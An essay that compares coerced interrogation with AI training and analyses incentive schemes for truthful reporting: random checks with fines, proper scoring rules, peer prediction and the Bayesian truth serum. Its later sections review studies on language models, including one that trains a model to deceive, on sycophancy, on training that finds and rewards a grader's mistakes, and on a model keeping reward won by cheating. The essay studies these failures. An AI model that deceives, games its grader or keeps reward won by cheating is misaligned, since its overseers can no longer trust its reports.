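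Researchers can also run comparisons on models that nobody could run on a prisoner, such as questioning one copy with pressure and an identical copy without it. Answering the question about the CIA programme that John Brennan called "unknowable" would have required this experiment. They can also plant a secret in some models and not in others, then count both missed secrets and false reports of one. Some claims about software are easy to check because AI reports now often include a short program that triggers the flaw. The program shows only that the flaw exists, so a maintainer still has to decide whether it matters.

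Asking many copies of a model the same question is only a limited check on the answer, because the copies share the same training. Their agreement is no more independent than agreement among prisoners after the same analyst has told them all what to say.

The comparison between coercive interrogation and AI training concerns only the reliability of the answers. It does not require models to suffer, because training makes answers that satisfy a grader more likely without needing pain as a motive, as interrogation did. Nor does it extend the moral and legal case against torture to AI training.

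Training may be worse than coercion in one respect, because it can search far more thoroughly for a grader's mistakes. Suppose that one in every 10,000 possible answers is false but would fool the grader. A prisoner who tries 20 stories has about a 0.2 percent chance of finding one. A training run that tries a million answers will find about 100, reward each of them and make similar answers more likely. The habit also stays with the model in every later conversation until somebody notices and retrains it, whereas Mohammed withdrew the Montana story three months after the coercion stopped.

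## How to reward reports whose truth is seldom checked

A manager who can't check every claim can check a random sample. If the penalty for a false claim is large enough, a collector will lose by inventing claims even though most of them go undetected. This applies whether the reward is money, a promotion or an AI system's training score.

### Random checks and fines

Suppose a collector earns *r* for each claim. A false claim comes to light with probability *a*, and the collector then forfeits *r* and pays a fine *f*. On average, an invented claim is worth

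(1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *f* = *r* − *a*(*r* + *f*)

Inventing claims therefore loses money when

*a* > *r* ÷ (*r* + *f*)

If *r* is 1 and *f* is 4, the threshold is 20 percent. An invented claim makes an average profit of 0.5 when 10 percent of false claims are detected, and an average loss of 0.5 when 30 percent are. A larger fine allows fewer checks, and a fine of 19 lowers the threshold to 5 percent. With no fine, the threshold is 100 percent, which means checking every claim before paying for it. The curl project charged no fine when it paid for bug reports, and its maintainers had to read all of them.

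The threshold applies to the chance that a false claim is exposed, which can be lower than the chance that it is checked. If investigators recognise only half of the false claims they examine, they have to examine 40 percent of all claims to expose 20 percent of the false ones. The checks also have to be unpredictable, because collectors may otherwise take care only with the claims they expect someone to check, as CIA staff suspected the detainee Khalid Sheikh Mohammed of doing.

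Manheim recommends secrecy and randomisation against this sort of gaming, but warns that secrecy makes a system seem less fair and damages trust. Announcing how many claims get checked, but not which ones, avoids much of that problem. Manheim also advises managers to imagine how people will game a measure before adopting it. Here, the obvious way is to be vague, because nobody can disprove a report that a man "may be planning something". The manager should therefore reward only claims specific enough to be disproved.

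### When saying nothing is safest

Honest collectors also make mistakes, and the fine falls on them too. If a collector thinks a claim has probability *p* of being true, he can expect to earn

*r* − (1 − *p*) × *a* × (*r* + *f*)

With the same payment and fine and a 30 percent chance of exposure, this is positive only if *p* is above one third. He would therefore not report a bomb plot that he thought 30 percent likely to be real, even though the consumer would want to hear about it. With a fine of 19, he would report only claims that he thought at least 83 percent likely. Saying nothing earns zero whatever the fine, so harsh checks can lead to no reports instead of many bad ones.

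A bonus for verified claims encourages collectors to report some of the uncertain claims that the fine had discouraged. Suppose checkers confirm 30 percent of true claims, and each confirmation earns the collector an extra 2. If the fine stays at 4, the collector now gains on average by reporting any claim that is at least 24 percent likely to be true. An invented claim still loses the collector 0.5 on average, because it has almost no chance of earning the bonus.

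The manager can also pay for a well-founded report that a source knows nothing. At Abu Ghraib, such a report would often have been the most accurate one an interrogator could write. Nobody can prove that a man is ignorant, so the check has to cover the collector's work, including what he asked and which records he compared with the answers. Suppose a sound report earns the collector 0.5, and a collector who skipped the work or hid a lead faces the same fine and the same 30 percent chance of exposure. An unfounded report then loses him 0.85 on average.

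### Why a fine fails on a coerced source

These calculations assume that silence costs nothing. Under coercion, a prisoner who truthfully says he knows nothing can expect more of the same treatment. Let *c* be the harm he expects from that answer. If a false story brings relief but has a probability *a* of exposure, which would bring harm *f*, he is better off inventing one when

*a* × *f* < *c*

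If *c* is 10 and *f* is 4, he will invent a story even if he is certain that his questioners will expose it. More pressure raises *c* and makes lying more attractive. A harsher penalty for lying could stop the inventions, but he would still have nothing true to offer and would suffer *c* for saying so.

A fine can influence a collector because he is free not to file a report. A prisoner who knows nothing has a similar freedom only if he can say "I don't know" without being harmed, which requires ending the coercion.

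### Scoring stated confidence

A collector who can state how sure he is no longer has to choose between making a flat claim and staying silent, but some payment rules encourage him to exaggerate. Suppose he earns the probability he stated if the claim is true, and one minus that probability if it is false. If he is 70 percent sure and says so, his expected payment is 0.58. If he says he is certain, it rises to 0.70.

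Under a proper scoring rule, people expect the highest score when they state what they believe. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) lists three such rules. In a simple version of the quadratic rule, a collector who states probability *q* scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the claim is true and 1 − *q*² if it is false. The table shows the result for a collector who is 70 percent sure.

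| Stated confidence | Score if true | Score if false | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Misstating a belief adds the square of the misstatement to the expected loss. Saying 90 percent when you believe 70 adds 0.2², or 0.04. The manager can score a random sample of claims and ignore the rest, as long as the stated confidence doesn't affect which claims are sampled.

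The rule pays 0.75 for saying "50 percent" about anything, so a collector could still earn more by filing more claims. Paying only for improvement on the estimate already in the file removes that profit. If the file implied 20 percent and the collector reports his honest estimate of 70 percent, his expected gain is 0.5², or 0.25, while someone who repeats the file's estimate gains nothing. The consumer then has to record what the file implied before each report arrived.

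### Peer prediction

Scoring rules need ground truth for at least the sampled claims. Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues designed for product reviews and similar ratings, uses another person's report instead.

In their example, half of all products are good. Buyers have a good experience with 85 percent of good products and 45 percent of bad ones. A buyer who has a bad experience should still think there is a 54 percent chance that the next buyer will have a good one. If the website paid reviewers for agreeing with each other, she would expect to earn more by falsely reporting a good experience.

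Peer prediction turns a buyer's report into a forecast of another buyer's report. If she reports a good experience, the forecast gives a 71 percent chance that the other buyer will report a good one. If she reports a bad experience, that chance is 54 percent. Her score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the other buyer's actual report. After a bad experience, her expected score is −0.69 if she reports honestly and −0.75 if she reports falsely, so she does better by being honest even though she expects most buyers to report good experiences.

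The method assumes that the scorer knows how common good products are and how often good and bad products each lead to a good experience, and that the raters share those beliefs. It also assumes that the raters' experiences are independent for a given product quality, and that each rater expects the others to be honest.

Raters can defeat this scoring method by colluding. With the same figures, honest raters average −0.63. If they all agree to report a good experience every time, each scores −0.34 and is paid more, but the reviews contain no information. A rater who reported a bad experience instead would score −0.62, so nobody has a reason to leave the agreement.

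A shared bias can do similar damage even when prisoners haven't agreed on a story. Peer prediction would reward two prisoners for matching stories even if both stories came from the same leading question. Miller and colleagues mention a related problem with "yes men", whose reports mix what they know with what they expect their boss to say. No scoring method can fully separate the two. A coerced prisoner who has worked out what his questioner believes is in the same position.

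### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Dražen Prelec found a scoring method that doesn't require the scorer's advance knowledge. The method, described in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004), asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It gives high scores to answers that are more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 100 shopkeepers say whether they have paid a bribe to a militia. All of them predict that 20 percent will say yes, but 30 percent do. The main part of each person's score is

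ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

A "yes" scores ln(30/20), or 0.41, and a "no" scores ln(70/80), or −0.13. Accurate predictions earn a separate reward.

Honest answers score well because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. A shopkeeper who has paid a bribe tends to think bribes are more common than his neighbours realise, so he expects more people to answer "yes" than the group predicts. Prelec showed that truthful answers have the highest expected score even for people who believe they hold a minority view.

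The method works only if there are many shopkeepers, they start from shared background beliefs, and each expects the others to answer honestly. Even then, it rewards sincerity rather than truth. If a false rumour of witchcraft has convinced more villagers than anyone predicted, those who repeat it will score well.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. One third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise the invented items, and paying participants by their scores made them more truthful. Here the researchers knew which answers were false, so they could check whether the method worked.

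### Tests on language models

Developers have begun to try these methods on AI systems for questions without an answer key. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several different models judge another model's answers and earn rewards that depend on one another's judgements. Chen and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the judges settle on truthful reports without any correct answers to learn from.

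In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction for training. A small model estimates how likely one participant's answer is, then estimates it again after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant gets a higher score if its answer improved the estimate. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then retrained it on these scores. It recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the model that produced the scores was about 60 times smaller.

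Having a model grade the answers directly worked much worse when the grader was weak. Graders did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with a hundredfold difference in size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't solve the problem itself and has to rely on the other participant's answer, so it matters more whether that answer is helpful or misleading.

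The method was much less reliable outside technical subjects. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. The method could also fail with a larger scoring model. With one of 7 billion parameters, correct answers tended to score slightly lower than incorrect ones.

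Qiu and colleagues also tested what happens when several participants deceive. With one scoring model, deceivers scored higher than honest participants once two of the four were deceptive. With a smaller scoring model, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The researchers' proofs cover a participant who deceives alone, not a group that colludes.

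In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained models on Prelec's score. After a user expressed an opinion, a small model answered each true-or-false question 64 times, and the researchers treated the 64 answers as the group. The user's opinion changed the model's answer to 23 percent of the test questions before training and 4 percent afterwards. Accuracy under this pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent.

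The result did not carry over well to other models. The rate barely changed on three of the four others, and on the fourth the researchers had to pick a version by hand because training had gone wrong. That model had started giving the same answer to everything, which kept users from changing its answer but did not make it honest. Unanimous answers score zero, so once a model always gives the same answer, the scores provide no training signal to change it. Mytsyk and colleagues also proved that a group that always tells the truth gets the same score as one that always says the opposite.

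Training on correct answers did at least as well as training on Prelec's score, with about one eightieth of the computation, so the score is mainly of interest where no correct answers exist. Its limits matter most in those cases, and Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledged that if a model's beliefs are wrong, training on the score will preserve the error.

Language models share many errors, which undermines any method that compares their answers. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, collected 125 answers to each question from five models and found that no way of combining them was consistently more accurate than a single answer. They also tried choosing the answer that was more common than the models had predicted, which is what Prelec's method rewards. On a small set of expert-level questions, doing the reverse was right 80 percent of the time.

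The models even agreed when there was nothing to know. Given a string of random characters and told to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs agreed well above chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. If the errors of *n* sources all have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, averaging them reduces random error only as much as this many independent sources would:

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Fifteen sources with a correlation of 0.35 are equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones, and adding more sources would never raise that figure to three.

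In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but a majority vote does not reveal which one.

Using models from different companies may not help, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. Comparing models is still useful when their errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between models can help select correct answers to reasoning problems, but that no measure of agreement can detect when they all make the same mistake.

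### Questions with known answers

An organisation can find out how often a source invents things by mixing in questions to which it already knows the answers. If someone makes up 30 percent of his answers, an organisation that asks ten such questions will catch at least one invention 97 percent of the time. These questions have to look like the others, since a source who can spot them will be careful only with those.

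The CIA could have included a face that no prisoner could have seen among the photographs it showed them. Suppose that 60 percent of prisoners recognised a real associate and 30 percent claimed to recognise the stranger. The likelihood ratio of a recognition would then be only 2, and analysts would have known to treat other identifications with caution. The face would have to belong to somebody long dead or to nobody at all, because a false identification could otherwise lead to an innocent person's arrest.

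Known-answer questions measure a source's general reliability, but they can't identify which of his other claims are false. They also cover only subjects the organisation understands. A prisoner may be accurate about old training camps, which his questioners can check, and invent everything about future plots.

### Evaluators, records and corrections

Whoever judges the answers should not depend on the collector for information, money or promotion. The CIA's arrangement, in which contractors helped to assess their own techniques, failed on all three counts. Even an independent evaluator who is rewarded for each error found has a reason to label true answers as errors, so a second reviewer should recheck a random sample of the verdicts and count wrongful rejections as well as missed errors.

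Evaluators also need to know who supplied each fact. A useful record shows who first mentioned it, the question that came just before, and the date. The simplest way to get this is an unedited recording of the whole interview. In the Montana case, such a record would have let evaluators trace the idea of recruiting converts back to the CIA officer's misreading. Analysts could also use it to count a claim's separate origins instead of the reports that mention it.

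The same records make corrections possible. When a claim turns out to be false, someone has to find every report that relied on it and warn the people who read those reports. Someone also has to tell the collector, so that he can learn which of his methods produce errors.

The collector is often the first to realise that a claim was wrong. If he withdraws it, he gives up the payment of 1. If he keeps quiet and false claims are discovered 30 percent of the time, he can expect to lose 1.5, so withdrawing is better. At 10 percent he can expect to lose only 0.5, so he will keep quiet. The break-even point is again 20 percent. Letting him keep part of the payment when he withdraws a claim would encourage corrections, but he could then profit by inventing claims and withdrawing them. OpenAI's confession training carries a similar risk, because a model that admits to cheating keeps the reward it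 got by cheating.

### Non-coercive interviewing as policy

Some governments have changed how they question people instead of trying to correct the results afterwards. In the early 1990s, after courts had overturned several notorious convictions based on false confessions, police in England and Wales adopted a method called PEACE, which aims for reliable information rather than a confession. The letters stand for planning and preparation, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluation. Officers ask for a full account, compare it with the evidence, and put any contradictions to the suspect.

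Evaluations of PEACE have mostly measured how well officers interview. Colin Clarke and Rebecca Milne's national evaluation for the Home Office (2001) found that interviewing had improved since the reform, but that officers who had taken the course differed little from those who had not. The recording of interviews and a change in police culture may therefore have contributed as much to the improvement as the training did.

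Laurence Alison and colleagues studied a setting closer to intelligence work in *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results* (2013), analysing 418 video recordings of British police interviews with terrorism suspects. Interviewers who were respectful and adapted to the suspect got more useful information, while even a little hostility reduced it. The measure of success, "interview yield", counted information that was useful as evidence, so it was better than a count of reports, but it did not measure precision. Courts later convicted all of the suspects, so the study can't show how the same approach affects innocent people.

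Both studies were observational, and suspects who are willing to talk may also be easier to treat with respect. The experiments comparing interrogation methods are stronger evidence about cause, but their stakes are much lower. The case for non-coercive interviewing rests on both kinds of evidence together, because nobody has published the share of true claims in a representative sample of real intelligence interviews.

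In 2016 Juan Méndez, then the United Nations' expert on torture, called for an international standard for interviews. Specialists completed it in 2021 as the Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering, usually called the Méndez Principles. They cover legal safeguards, rapport, vulnerable people, training and accountability. They are not binding, so a government that endorses them still has to change its own rules and training.

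In 2010 the Obama administration tried to bring about the change by setting up the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, with staff from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the CIA and the Defense Department. It had one arm to question important terrorism suspects without coercion and another to fund research on what worked. *Torture and Institutional Design* (Knowles, 2020) reports that the group had about 50 staff and had sent out interrogation teams about 34 times by early 2016. The group says its research led to more than 100 peer-reviewed publications.

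The group's interrogations were mostly secret, so outsiders can't compare their accuracy with the CIA's. Congress had required the group to report on interrogation methods, but it neither assessed the coercive methods that the Army's manual still allowed nor proposed changes to the manual.

The group depended on the agencies it was meant to change. It belonged to the FBI, and other agencies had to set aside their own interrogators to use its teams. In early 2016 its director said publicly that coercive methods do not work, and the FBI pushed him out that year after he clashed with FBI leaders over the group's mission. The FBI kept teaching its own agents an older, confession-focused method. From 2017 the group seems to have conducted no interrogations, and it lost research funding. The first head of its research arm resigned in protest.

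Knowles blames the incentives of national security agencies. An agency can seldom win money or prestige by reporting that all is well, and it suffers badly if it misses an attack. Its staff therefore want as much information about threats as possible, and coercion is more likely to produce it, "even when such information is inaccurate". Secrecy then helps to hide the errors. This is close to the proxy explanation for the CIA programme. It is plausible but unproven, because Knowles infers the motives from general research on bureaucracies, and most of the details of the group's decline come from a single Politico article.

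The legal limits have lasted better than the group's influence. In 2015 Congress wrote most of Obama's restrictions into law, and they apply to every agency whether or not it uses the group's teams. Wikipedia's *High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group* still listed the group as active in March 2026, but that doesn't show it was still questioning anyone.
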